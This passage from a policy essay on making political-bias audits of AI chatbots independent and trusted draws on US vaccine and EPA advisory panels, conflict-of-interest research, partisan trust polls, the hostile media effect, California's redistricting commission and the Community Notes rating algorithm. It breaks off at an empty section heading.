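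None of this helps much if the body can expire. ACIP's charter ends after two years unless officials renew it, and a mistake over a notice made it lapse. Expiry dates make sense for committees that have outlived their purpose, but they are risky for a bias audit because a company or an agency can end the audit by doing nothing, without ever having to defend the decision. An audit's charter should stay in force until someone validly replaces it, and anyone who wants to end the audit should have to say so publicly and give reasons before the next model comes out.

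## Whether conflict-of-interest rules protect independence

Kennedy defended dismissing the vaccine committee partly by citing its members' conflicts of interest. Few people will argue that someone with a stake in a finding should help decide it, so a conflict rule is also a respectable way to remove people for other reasons. The record of federal panels suggests that financial ties bias votes, usually modestly, and that whoever writes a conflict rule can use it to favor one side.

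### Disclosure, recusal, waivers and bars

Members of federal panels disclose their ties so that others can judge those ties. A member with a conflict may have to recuse, which means staying out of the matter concerned, unless a waiver lets them take part. A bar keeps a person off the panel altogether.

The basic recusal rule is a criminal law, the United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). It bars federal employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in matters they know could affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, minor child, business partner, employer or prospective employer. Giving advice counts as taking part. The law also covers "special government employees", the usual status of outside experts who sit on a panel in their own right.

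The official who appointed a panel member can waive this rule by certifying in writing that the need for the member outweighs the potential conflict. The Office of Government Ethics, which writes the detailed rules, also lets members work on general matters that affect their employer only as one of a class. In *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020), the D.C. Circuit cited the office's example of a chemist at a drug company developing an AIDS vaccine, who may help set standards for trials of all AIDS vaccines.

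ACIP, the vaccine committee, had stricter rules. According to Pharmacy Times' *Department of Health and Human Services Reconstitutes ACIP, Removing 17 Sitting Members*, they barred employees of vaccine makers, their immediate families, holders of vaccine patents and manufacturers' board members from membership. Researchers who ran vaccine studies could serve. But under the policy in CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*, a member with a tie to one vaccine can't discuss or vote on it, and can't vote on the manufacturer's other products or on competing vaccines.

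These rules still let the appointing official grant a waiver to an ally and refuse one to a critic. The official may also be able to avoid the rules by relabeling a member as a "representative" of an outside group, because the rules don't cover representatives. *Conflict-of-Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees*, from ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure, found that agencies' choice of label "often appears arbitrary".

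Conflict-of-interest rules also depend on someone reviewing the disclosure forms. GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees*, a report by Congress's audit office, examined 74 forms from members of Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) panels. Seventeen lacked an ethics official's signature and date certifying that the member complied with the rules. At times in 2017, the EPA's ethics office had fewer than three full-time positions.

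### What financial ties do to votes

The best evidence comes from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) drug advisory panels, whose members declare their conflicts of interest and often vote yes or no on a particular product. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) studied 221 meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting participant declared a financial conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but only 1 percent of members recused themselves.

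In an analysis of votes at 76 meetings, participants with any conflict were about 10 percent more likely to vote for the drug than those without one. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made the margin less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at 8, but it wouldn't have changed the winning side at any of the 76.

Ties to a competitor were associated with voting *for* the drug, while ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect. This is odd, because if money alone drove the votes, someone paid by a rival should want the drug to fail. Lurie and colleagues caution that they had only 11 usable meetings for studying ties to the maker. They also suggest that people with ties to any drug company may already think well of the industry. If so, a conflict rule partly screens people for their view of the industry.

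Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. She compared each group's odds of voting in favor of the drug's maker with the odds for members who had no ties. The last column gives her results as probabilities, assuming that a member without ties votes yes 60 percent of the time.

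| Member's ties | Odds compared with no ties | Chance of a yes vote (if 60% without ties) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the maker and its competitors | 1.16 times (could be chance) | 64% |
| The maker only | 1.49 times | 69% |
| The maker's advisory board, and no rival's | 4.97 times | 88% |

Neither study was an experiment. Companies choose whom to pay and may prefer people who already like their products, so the figures could overstate the effect of the money. This matters less to someone choosing a panel, who can expect friendlier votes from these members either way.

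*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes contrary evidence from Joseph Golek and James Cooper, who used stock prices to measure how investors expected each panel to vote. Panels with conflicted members made up most of their sample but produced only 42 percent of the approvals that surprised investors. This fits Lurie's finding that ties rarely reverse an outcome. But investors can find out who sits on a panel. If they expect friendly members to vote yes, a biased approval won't surprise them, and the method will miss it.

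Votes from members with conflicts of interest rarely change a panel's decision, but the exceptions can be serious. In 2005 a panel considered whether three painkillers were too risky to stay on the market. Advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56 percent for the other advisers. Without the paid consultants, the panel would have recommended withdrawing two of the three. A bias panel that splits four to three over a list of settled facts would be just as vulnerable to conflicted votes.

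Money also reaches panels indirectly. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied these representatives at FDA drug meetings. At 38 percent of 234 meetings, at least one of them was active in an advocacy group that took drug company money that year. At 11 percent of the meetings, the group received money from the maker of the drug under review. The FDA treats such ties as a matter of appearance, and it has never posted the waivers it grants for them.

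In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would limit company employees' service on its panels and give patients and caregivers a larger role. The industry members on drug panels had no vote, and their employers were publicly known. The patients and caregivers added under the new policy may have funding that nobody has checked.

### The charge against the vaccine committee

A federal inspector general reviewed ethics forms filed in 2007 for all 17 of the CDC's advisory committees at the time and found errors or omissions, such as information in the wrong section, in 97 percent of them. The review did not find serious conflicts among most members. Kennedy has said that 97 percent of ACIP's members had conflicts, a number that MPR News' *RFK says most vaccine advisers have conflicts of interest* (2025) traces to this review.

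Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, counted the conflicts that members declared at 99 ACIP voting meetings. The average share of members declaring a conflict fell from 42.8 percent in 2000 to 5.0 percent in 2024. From 2016 on it averaged 6.2 percent, which is less than one person at a meeting with about 14 voting members. Research funding was by far the most common type of conflict, and under 1 percent of members declared consulting fees or stock.

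Kennedy's complaint would have been much stronger 25 years earlier. Barron's' *Fact Checking RFK Jr.'s Attack on Government Vaccine Experts* reports that a House investigation in 2000 found enforcement of ACIP's conflict rules to be "weak to nonexistent". By 2024, declared ties were too few to have controlled the committee's votes. In CIDRAP's *Despite RFK Jr claims, conflicts of interest among federal vaccine advisers*, Lurie, a former FDA official who now runs a consumer advocacy group, agrees with Kennedy that conflicts matter but says he is wrong about how common they were.

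The study relies on members' own declarations, so it can't detect ties that members hid, and it may also include past ties that the CDC didn't regard as conflicts. It also measures only financial ties, whereas some critics of the old committee use "capture" to mean that people who have spent their careers on vaccines tend to favor them. Disclosure forms can't settle that concern, and a rule barring such people would exclude them for their expertise.

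Kennedy's remedy was also out of proportion to the problem the study measured. When one member in 14 has a conflict, recusal can deal with it, but he dismissed all 17 members.

### The EPA's ban on its own grantees

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from the agency's advisory panels. He argued in a short memo that such grants could create "the appearance or reality of potential interference" with a member's independence. Grantees from state, tribal and local governments were exempt. The old policy let grantees serve but required them to stay out of matters concerning their own grants.

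Pruitt placed no new limit on people who worked for the companies the EPA regulates. According to *D.C. Circuit Rejects Trump Reforms of EPA Science Advisory Committees*, a post on the mostly libertarian law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he wanted to rid the panels of what he and others saw as a bias toward regulation.

GAO compared the membership of two of the panels before and after.

| Members | January 2017 | March 2018 |
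|---|---|---|
| Academics on the Science Advisory Board | 36 of 47 (77%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Academics on the Board of Scientific Counselors | 11 of 17 (65%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Industry employees on the Board of Scientific Counselors | 1 of 17 | 3 of 15 |
| Government employees on the Board of Scientific Counselors | 3 of 17 | 6 of 15 |

The grant ban doesn't account for all of this. Five of the scientific counselors had already served the maximum six years, and the EPA told GAO that it had deliberately cut the share of academics on the Science Advisory Board. Still, that share had barely changed in the same months after the previous president took office in 2009.

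The ban on grantees could shift a panel's opinion even though it doesn't mention opinion. A university scientist who studies how smoke damages lungs may well need public money, while a scientist employed by a refinery doesn't. If the two tend to disagree about regulation, excluding grantees moves the panel toward the refinery's view. The panel probably loses expertise as well. *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020), by the Emmett Clinic, a Harvard law clinic that filed briefs against the ban, points out that EPA grants are very competitive, so their winners are likely to be leaders in their fields.

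Pruitt's defenders can make a good argument by comparing agency funding with industry funding. On the vaccine committee, research funding from a company counts as a conflict of interest, and it was the most common one. A scientist whose laboratory depends on EPA funding has a similar reason to please the EPA, and FACA is supposed to protect advice from the appointing authority as well as from special interests. Anyone who wants industry funding treated as a conflict should therefore have to explain why agency funding is different. The EPA also told GAO that a board with 77 percent of its members from universities was out of balance.

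Unlike a drug company, which profits if its drug wins approval, the EPA gains nothing obvious from a particular research result, and it awards its grants through peer-reviewed competition. Pruitt also exempted state officials who depend on EPA grants from the ban, though they have the same reason to please the agency. Recusal already covered cases in which members would have been judging their own work. These points show that the ban was badly suited to its purpose, but not that agency money is harmless.

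The ban lasted about two and a half years. Trial courts in Washington and Massachusetts first ruled that they had no power to review it, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program recounts, but appeals courts overturned both decisions. A federal court in New York struck the ban down on April 15, 2020, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out*.

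Six days later the D.C. Circuit ruled for the scientists who had sued in Washington. Pruitt had not explained why he was abandoning the old policy or considered whether the ban would keep out the best-qualified people. He had also skipped the Office of Government Ethics, which has to approve stricter ethics rules. But the judges rejected the claim that the EPA could never go beyond the government-wide rules, and wrote that it could exclude people it used to allow, provided it explained why. As in Kennedy's case, a more patient official could have excluded the same people lawfully.

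An agency could easily use a conflict-of-interest rule to skew the membership of a panel that audits AI models. A ban on anyone with a federal research grant would appear to protect independence, but it would remove many academics and leave think tank staff eligible. One safeguard is to test a proposed rule on the most recent list of nominees before adopting it, and publish how many people it would remove from each profession and each political side. A lopsided result wouldn't prove bad faith, but the agency would have to justify it before the rule took effect.

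### Ties that matter in an AI audit

Brundage et al.'s plan for an auditing profession already covers shareholdings, cooling-off periods and a public register of ties. Audits of political bias need a longer list of conflicts, because some of their auditors have ties to governments, parties or other companies' models.

| Tie | How it could sway the audit | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the audited company | Leniency toward the client | Publish the amount, and make it payable whatever the finding |
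| Free or discounted computing | Leniency, to keep the discount | Accept it only on terms open to every auditor |
| Shares in an AI company | A good score for that company or a bad one for its rivals | Bar, except for holdings through broad funds |
| Government contracts or grants | The finding that the current administration wants | Disclose, and recuse from audits for the same agency |
| Paid work for a party or campaign | The finding that the party wants | Bar for several years |
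| Donors | The finding that keeps them giving | Name the large ones |
| A media company's partnership with an AI company | Leniency toward the partner | Disclose it next to the score, and have someone else grade the partner |
| A judge model made by the audited company | Blind spots that the judge and the tested model share | Use an unconnected judge, or report several judges' scores |

Recusal works less well on an AI audit panel than on a vaccine panel. ACIP considers many vaccines, so a member with a tie to one can still vote on most of the others. But the leading AI companies all compete with one another. If an audit panel copied ACIP's rule on competing products, a member with a tie to OpenAI couldn't grade any of the leading models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

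Pham-Kanter's results suggest a milder rule that treats a tie to a single company as a serious problem and ties to several rivals as a smaller one. A former consultant to four AI companies has little reason to favor any one of them. They might still prefer an easy test that all four would pass, so the milder rule suits decisions about individual scores better than decisions about the test.

Judge models raise the same difficulty, since under ACIP's rule no AI company's model could grade any leading chatbot. But disclosure is more useful for a judge model than for a person, because anyone with the stored answers can have a different model grade them and measure how much the choice of judge mattered. There is no similar way to test how a consulting fee affected a panel member's vote.

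Some people with conflicts of interest will have to serve because the field is small. An FDA-commissioned study, described in Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Conflict Of Interest Waivers Get Support From Study*, concluded that assembling panels without conflicts would be expensive and slow, and perhaps not feasible in some fields. Lurie and colleagues were more hopeful, since 7 of the 16 drug committees they studied kept their conflict rates at or below 20 percent.

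The CDC's policy for its vaccine working groups is a reasonable model for conflict-of-interest waivers. It allows a waiver only if the group needs the person's expertise and no other available expert could fill the role, and it calls for regularly reminding the group of the conflict. An AI audit should also require that someone other than the appointing authority grant the waiver.

### Whether party affiliation is a conflict

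Federal conflict law covers financial interests, and party membership isn't one. That is sensible on most panels, because Democrats and Republicans can both evaluate a drug trial. But the parties are among those with the most to gain from the result of a political bias audit. A Republican who helps decide whether a chatbot is unfair to Republicans seems to be in a similar position to a shareholder who votes on a company's drug.

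Political conflicts of interest differ from financial ones because people can sell their shares but can't get rid of their opinions the same way. Almost everybody who knows enough about politics to judge a political answer prefers one party, and they would keep that preference even if they had to give up their party membership.

Holding a political opinion is different from depending on a party for work. Someone who votes Republican keeps the same job and income whatever the audit finds. Someone who works for a Republican campaign, or hopes for a post in the next Republican administration, could lose that work or post by reporting that a chatbot is fair. Paid party work and job-seeking therefore resemble the ties that conflict rules already cover, and it makes sense to bar auditors from both. Donating shows more commitment than voting, but the auditor gives money rather than receiving it,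 and so doesn't come to depend on the party. Disclosure is enough in that case.

Ordinary party affiliation is harder to write rules for. Auditors could be required to disclose it, chosen to balance the parties, or barred for having it, and each rule changes the pool of people who can serve. Suppose 200 people are qualified, and most of those who belong to a party are Democrats. Suppose also that one in ten Democrats and one in three Republicans would rather not serve if they had to publish their affiliation. A disclosure rule would then increase the Democrats' share of the party members willing to serve.

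| Rule (invented pool) | Democrats | Republicans | Unaffiliated | Total eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 110 | 30 | 60 | 200 |
| Publish each member's affiliation | 99 | 20 | 60 | 179 |
| Balance: three seats of nine for each group | 110 | 30 | 60 | 200 |
| Bar recent paid party work only | 100 | 25 | 60 | 185 |
| Bar all party members | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Disclosing panel members' political affiliations takes little effort and lets readers see whether the members' scores split along party lines. But it deters some people from serving, probably unevenly, since someone whose colleagues mostly vote the other way has more reason to keep their politics private. It also gives partisans an excuse to reject a finding without reading it. Publishing only the panel's total for each affiliation, and how each group's scores differed, would keep most of the benefit with less harm to individual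 members.

Balancing a panel by party keeps everyone eligible but makes some seats much easier to win. In this pool, 37 Democrats compete for each Democratic seat but only 10 Republicans for each Republican seat, so the panel may turn away a better-qualified Democrat. Party labels are also easy to abuse. Many states don't register voters by party, and an official who has to appoint three Republicans can look for three who agree with Democrats. The rule works better if each side's own groups nominate its members.

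A complete bar on people affiliated with a party does the most damage, because it removes 70 percent of the pool and the remaining group isn't neutral. Suppose that 40 of the 60 people left lean Democratic, 10 lean Republican and 10 lean neither way. A panel of nine drawn at random from them would have an average of six Democratic leaners and 1.5 Republican leaners. It would tilt left even though it was officially nonpartisan. An appointing authority that wanted loyalists could still get them by choosing people who had never joined a party.

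Balancing therefore seems the best of the three for the people who decide what counts as a fair answer or a settled fact. It isn't worth the trouble for statisticians and engineers, because others can check their work by rerunning it.

Even the narrow bar on paid party work needs careful drafting, because many people do political work for think tanks, advocacy groups and media companies that are formally independent of the parties. A rule that named only the parties would miss them, just as the FDA's rules on direct payments missed patient representatives whose groups took drug company money. The rule should describe the activity, such as paid work to elect candidates or advance a party's program, and apply regardless of employer.

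## Whether good procedure earns trust across parties

Rules about donors and party work can help an audit panel reach its findings independently, but they can't make readers believe those findings. Most readers will never look at the charter or the disclosure forms.

An audit of political bias needs both independence and public trust. A bridge inspection can be useful without public trust because engineers will still repair the bridge, but a bias audit exists largely to tell people who can't test a model themselves whether it treats their side fairly. If one party's voters reject the findings, the audit has failed them, and their politicians can replace the auditors at little political risk. A captured audit that everyone trusts is worse, because it hides the model's slant. Even a well-chosen reviewer can fail to persuade people. In 2019, former Republican senator Jon Kyl's review of alleged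 anti-conservative bias at Facebook drew complaints from both left and right.

People can consider a decision-maker impartial without considering it the most legitimate. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed US Facebook users decisions about posts and varied who had supposedly made them: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that participants considered the algorithm the most impartial but the expert panel more legitimate. A judge model in a bias audit could likewise seem impartial but less legitimate than a panel of experts.

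### Trust in the CDC by party

When Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee, he said "a clean sweep" was needed to restore public confidence in vaccine science. Three polling series give a rough measure of how that confidence changed afterward.

| Poll | Democrats, earlier | Democrats, later | Republicans, earlier | Republicans, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF: trust the CDC on vaccines, September 2023 and January 2026 | 88% | 55% | 40% | 43% |
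| Gallup: CDC does an excellent or good job, 2024 and September 2026 | 65% | 20% | 19% | 32% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont: trust the CDC's health recommendations, spring 2025 and spring 2026 | 92% | 34% | 63% | 67% |

The first row comes from KFF, a health policy research group whose latest poll on this question (KFF, 2026) surveyed 1,426 adults. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports the Gallup figures. Gallup surveyed 1,000 adults, about 600 of whom answered the question about the CDC. The third poll, *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, surveyed 2,205 adults.

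The levels differ partly because the questions differ. Someone can think the CDC is doing a bad job and still trust what it publishes about measles. But in all three series, Democrats lost far more trust than Republicans gained. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025), at the University of Pennsylvania, also found that by August 2025 Republican gains in confidence in the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration were about a quarter the size of Democratic losses.

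So the new leadership lost much of one party's trust and gained only a little of the other's. Even its natural supporters were divided. Among backers of Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement who had heard about the January 2026 cuts to the childhood schedule, 28 percent told KFF that the cuts made them trust federal health agencies more, and 27 percent said less.

Trust has since stopped falling. In July 2026, KFF (2026) found that 58 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans trusted the CDC, though this time it asked about health information in general.

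### How much the committee explains

Much of this decline may have come before the dismissals, in which case they didn't cause all of it. *ASAPH W30 Confidence in Health Care Providers and Federal Health Agencies Items* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) has the full series from Annenberg's panel survey, which fits between the KFF polls.

| Situation | Democrats who trust the CDC on vaccines (KFF) | All adults confident in the CDC (Annenberg) |
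|---|---|---|
| Biden in office | 88% (September 2023) | 72% (September 13–30, 2024; 1,744 people) |
| Trump in office, Kennedy not yet confirmed | No poll | 67% (January 30–February 10, 2025; 1,716) |
| Kennedy in office, old committee in place | 70% (April 2025; 1,380) | 66% (April 15–28, 2025; 1,653) |
| Committee replaced | 72% (July 8–14, 2025; 1,283) | 64% (August 5–18, 2025; 1,699) |
| New committee's votes and the January cuts | 55% (January 13–20, 2026; 1,426) | 60% (February 3–17, 2026; 1,650) |
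| Court order in force | No comparable poll | 61% (August 4–17, 2026; 1,904) |

In KFF's polling, which samples adults of all parties, Democrats' trust fell 33 points, 18 of them by April 2025, before the dismissals. In Annenberg's series, trust fell 11 points, 5 of them before Kennedy took office. A change of president seems to have been enough to lower many people's trust.

A month after the dismissals, KFF (2025) found that Democrats' trust was about the same as in April. Four in ten adults said they didn't know enough to say whether Kennedy had made major or minor changes to vaccine policy. Few people keep track of who sits on advisory committees, and an audit panel's members will probably be no better known.

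The later drop, from 72 to 55 percent, is too big to be sampling error. Each party's figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the difference between two polls has a margin of about √(6² + 6²), or 8.5 points. But in those six months, the government fired the CDC's director, the CDC's chief medical officer resigned, the new committee voted to change vaccine advice, and the CDC cut the childhood schedule without consulting the committee. No poll can separate the effects of these events, because there is no comparison group of Americans whose vaccine committee stayed the same.

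The Harvard poll also complicates the timing, because it still had Democrats at 92 percent in spring 2025 and recorded nearly all of their decline after that. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the committee's replacement was one part of a larger change that Democrats disliked.

KFF also asked whether people had at least some confidence that federal health agencies act independently of outside interests. The share of Democrats who did was 41 percent in both July 2025 and January 2026, while their trust in the CDC's vaccine information fell 17 points. Their trust fell without any visible change in how independent they thought the agencies were, although "outside interests" may have made them think of drug companies instead of politicians.

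The old committee's careful procedures hadn't kept Republicans' trust either. Adkins reports that the share of Republicans who rated the CDC positively fell from 70 percent in 2019 to 16 percent in 2021. The pandemic, with its fights over masks and closures, explains much of the drop. But if a slow, orderly way of choosing vaccine advisers protects an agency's reputation across parties, it should have helped then, and it's hard to see that it did.

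### Experiments on who decides

No published experiment appears to have varied the party balance of an expert panel auditing an AI model and measured whether supporters of each party believe the result. The closest work is about social media.

In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023 who should decide whether a post is harmfully misleading. Respondents judged how legitimate each decision-maker would be if it reached a decision they disagreed with. The decision-makers included three-person panels of fact-checkers, journalists or subject experts, juries of ordinary people, an algorithm, the head of the company and a coin flip.

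People rated expert panels as more legitimate than basic lay juries or an algorithm. Republicans rated the experts lower than Democrats did, but still preferred them to a basic lay jury. People saw lay juries as more legitimate when they were politically balanced or nationally representative, when they were larger, when jurors needed some knowledge, and when jurors could discuss the post. They rated lay juries with all these improvements about as legitimate as the expert panels.

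This is encouraging for party balance, with two reservations. Martel and colleagues balanced the lay juries but not the expert panels, so their results don't show whether three Republican and three Democratic statisticians would be more widely believed than six statisticians whose politics aren't stated. The respondents also judged only descriptions, whereas a real panel has named members whose old posts a hostile newspaper can look up.

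Evidence on disclosing conflicts of interest comes mostly from medicine, and it is mixed. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. Doctors had less confidence in a trial when the summary disclosed industry funding, even if the trial was rigorous. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John and colleagues (2019) showed randomly chosen reviewers at a medical journal the authors' declared conflicts. Those reviewers rated the manuscripts about the same as the other reviewers did.

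Neither experiment found that disclosure made people trust the work more. Auditors should disclose ties because readers are entitled to know, and should expect to lose some readers' trust when they do. That loss of trust is also a reason to avoid such ties.

A finding that goes against the auditor's own side should be more convincing, since the auditor had a reason to say the opposite. Berinsky (2017) tested a similar idea in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, using the false claim that the 2010 health care law set up "death panels". A correction from a Republican politician, who would have gained from the rumor, was especially effective, and it worked on people in both parties. But in *Processing political misinformation*, Swire and colleagues (2017) had people read corrections of false statements by Donald Trump and found that the corrector's party made relatively little difference.

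These experiments are about politicians correcting single false claims. A panel's finding is duller and easier to ignore. It would be worth having a conservative auditor present a finding that a model is fair to conservatives, but the evidence doesn't justify expecting this to help much.

### The hostile media effect

Partisans often see neutral coverage as biased against them. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, and Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) demonstrated it in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*. They showed 144 Stanford students the same television news reports about the 1982 massacre in Beirut, in which a militia allied with Israel killed Palestinian and Lebanese civilians. Pro-Israeli students thought the reports were biased against Israel, and pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favor.

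The two groups even disagreed about what they had watched. Pro-Arab students recalled that 42 percent of the references to Israel were favorable and 26 percent unfavorable, while pro-Israeli students recalled 16 percent favorable and 57 percent unfavorable.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the effect. Hansen and Kim (2011) combined 34 of them in *Is the Media Biased Against Me?* and found a moderate effect overall. But in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, Gunther and Schmitt (2004) gave supporters and opponents of genetically modified food the same text, presented either as a newspaper article or as a student's essay, and each side found the article hostile to its views but not the essay. One explanation is that people worry more about a newspaper's influence on other readers than about a student essay's. If that's right, people will be more suspicious of an official audit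 that makes national news than of the same audit in an academic journal.

This is a problem for any auditor who finds a model neutral. If a model has no lean, but Republicans perceive it as leaning 10 points left and Democrats perceive it as leaning 5 points right, an accurate audit will disappoint both groups.

| Audit's finding (invented figures) | Distance from Republicans' impression | Distance from Democrats' impression |
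|---|---|---|
| No lean | 10 points | 5 points |
| 10 points left | None | 15 points |
| 5 points right | 15 points | None |

A false finding of bias in either direction would win the auditor supporters, who might also fund the next audit. A finding of no lean has no natural supporters, so an auditor who depends on partisan support has a reason to find some bias, even if no official or donor asks for it.

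Complaints from both sides don't show that an audit is about right, though auditors might be tempted to say they do. In this example, if the model leaned 3 points left and the audit reported zero, the audit would be wrong, but both sides would still complain.

The hostile media effect may be weaker for AI models. In the survey by Hall and his colleagues, both Democrats and Republicans saw most models as leaning left, but if the effect were acting alone, Democrats would have seen them as leaning right. Partisans can apparently still agree on the direction of a slant when it is clear enough, but they are likely to find it harder to agree on neutral cases.

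### Procedure, results and endorsement

One view is that people will accept a finding they dislike if they can see that the process was fair. The best evidence for this is that Martel's respondents still cared who had made a decision when they were told to assume they disagreed with it. Doherty and Wolak (2012), in *When Do the Ends Justify the Means?*, found that people judged a political process on its merits when it was clearly fair or clearly unfair, but relied on their existing views of the issue when its fairness was ambiguous.

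Most features of a bias audit are hard for outsiders to judge. Few people can tell whether a judge model's instructions are fair, but anyone can understand that each party's own groups chose three of the audit panel's nine members, or that the auditors published the questions before they saw any answers. Simple protections like these may earn more trust than complex ones that do more to prevent capture.

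The opposing view is that people judge a process by its result. Pan and colleagues found that whether people agreed with a decision affected its legitimacy more than who had made it. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* also found, among 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan, that the most consistent influence on legitimacy was whether the decision matched what the user wanted. American opinion of the Supreme Court fits this view too. Axios' *Supreme Court joins Trump, Congress in job approval slump* (2026) reports that Republican approval of the court fell from 79 to 58 percent in a year, which Gallup thinks may reflect rulings against Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship.

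People also adopt the opinions of groups they trust. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) asked 1,650 adults in February whose advice they would accept if the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics disagreed about giving newborns the hepatitis B vaccine. Forty-two percent chose the academy and 11 percent chose the CDC, while most of the rest were unsure or rejected both. The same survey found 67 percent confident in career scientists at federal health agencies and 43 percent in the agencies' leaders. Respondents may have valued the scientists' independence or simply disliked the leaders, and the survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

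The evidence suggests that results and party loyalty affect trust more than procedure does, but procedure has some effect, mostly when it is easy to understand. Timing therefore matters, because before an audit nobody knows which side the result will help, and a conservative group and a liberal one can both judge the method on its merits. If both publicly approve it at that stage, they can still object later, but they would have to explain what was wrong with a method they had accepted.

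An auditor can also earn some trust by testing many models over several years. If some turn out to lean left and others right, each side will have seen the auditor report both welcome and unwelcome results. A single finding of "no lean" can't show this, however careful the audit.

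## A charter for a bias audit, tested against attempts to capture it

An audit's charter can have political opponents approve the method before anyone knows the result, and give nobody a vote on the result. The illustrative charter below works this way, though no company or agency has adopted it. It has one version for a company and one for a federal agency, and its main mechanisms come from election mapmaking, social media and experimental psychology.

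### California's lottery for mapmakers

Legislators who draw election districts can draw them to keep their own party in power. In 2008 California's voters took that job away from the legislature and gave it to a Citizens Redistricting Commission. The legal text, in Common Cause's *California Redistricting Law* (2019), sets out how the state fills its 14 seats:

1. Any registered voter may apply. The state auditor removes people who, in the past ten years, ran for state or federal office, did paid work for a party or campaign, lobbied, or gave a candidate $2,000 or more in a year. Having a close relative who did any of these also disqualifies an applicant.
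2. Three government auditors, picked by lottery from different political groups, choose the 60 best-qualified applicants: 20 Democrats, 20 Republicans and 20 people from neither party.
3. The four party leaders in the legislature may each strike two names from every group of 20. They can't add any.
4. A lottery picks the first eight members, who choose the other six from the names left.

The commission ends up with five Democrats, five Republicans and four others. A map needs nine votes, including at least three from each group. If the commission can't agree, the state's supreme court appoints experts to draw the map. Members may discuss the maps with outsiders only at public hearings, and can't hold elected office in California for ten years. The governor can remove a member only for serious cause and with the consent of two-thirds of the state senate. The commission then fills the seat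 from the same group's unused applicants.

So no politician picks a commissioner, but the leaders do use their strikes. In 2020 they removed 24 of the 60 applicants, the most the law allows, according to the California Citizens Redistricting Commission's *Final Six Members of 2020 Citizens Redistricting Commission Selected* (2020). The USC Schwarzenegger Institute's *Redistricting Commission Diversity Report* found that the strikes meaningfully reduced the number of Latino applicants before the lottery.

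The law professor Justin Levitt records in his redistricting guide that California's commission passed its 2011 maps by 12 to 2 and 13 to 1, that every lawsuit against them failed, and that nobody sued over the 2021 maps. The commission's rules kept politicians out for over a decade. But in November 2025, in response to Republicans redrawing Texas's map, a majority of California's voters set those rules aside and let the legislature replace the commission's congressional map until the next census.

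### Agreement between people who usually disagree

On the social network X, volunteers write Community Notes, which correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method.

The software gives each rater and each note a position on a line, using only the pattern of past ratings. It then treats each rating as a sum:

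rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. If people like a note because it suits their side, the last term accounts for their ratings and the note's own helpfulness stays low. X's basic rule is to publish a note if its helpfulness is above 0.40 and its position isn't extreme.

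Suppose that 80 percent of raters are on the right, at position +1, and 20 percent are on the left, at −1. The average and leniency together total 0.3. Everyone on the right gives note A a 1 and everyone on the left gives it a 0, while both sides give note B 0.8 on average. Both notes average 0.8 overall, so a majority vote would treat them alike. But note A's helpfulness is the midpoint between the two sides' ratings, 0.5, minus 0.3, which is 0.2. Note B's is 0.8 minus 0.3, which is 0.5, so only note B appears.

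Auditors can use a simpler version because they can ask raters which party they support. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scores a statement by the lower of two groups' rates of agreement. Under a similar rule, note A scores 0 and note B scores 0.8.

In *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) compared Community Notes before and after X dropped majority voting in 2022. Raters split less cleanly into two camps afterward, and a measure of the split fell from 0.740 to 0.649. But negative ratings rose from 32 to 39 percent of their interactions, and X reached a decision on fewer notes. The platform changed in other ways during the same months, so the new rule may not explain all of these differences.

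Volunteer raters are the weak point of an audit. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which none of the good notes appeared when about 12 percent of raters consistently marked them down. An audit can largely avoid this by inviting a random sample of the public to rate, since a party can't easily get its own people into the sample.

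### Opponents who design the test together

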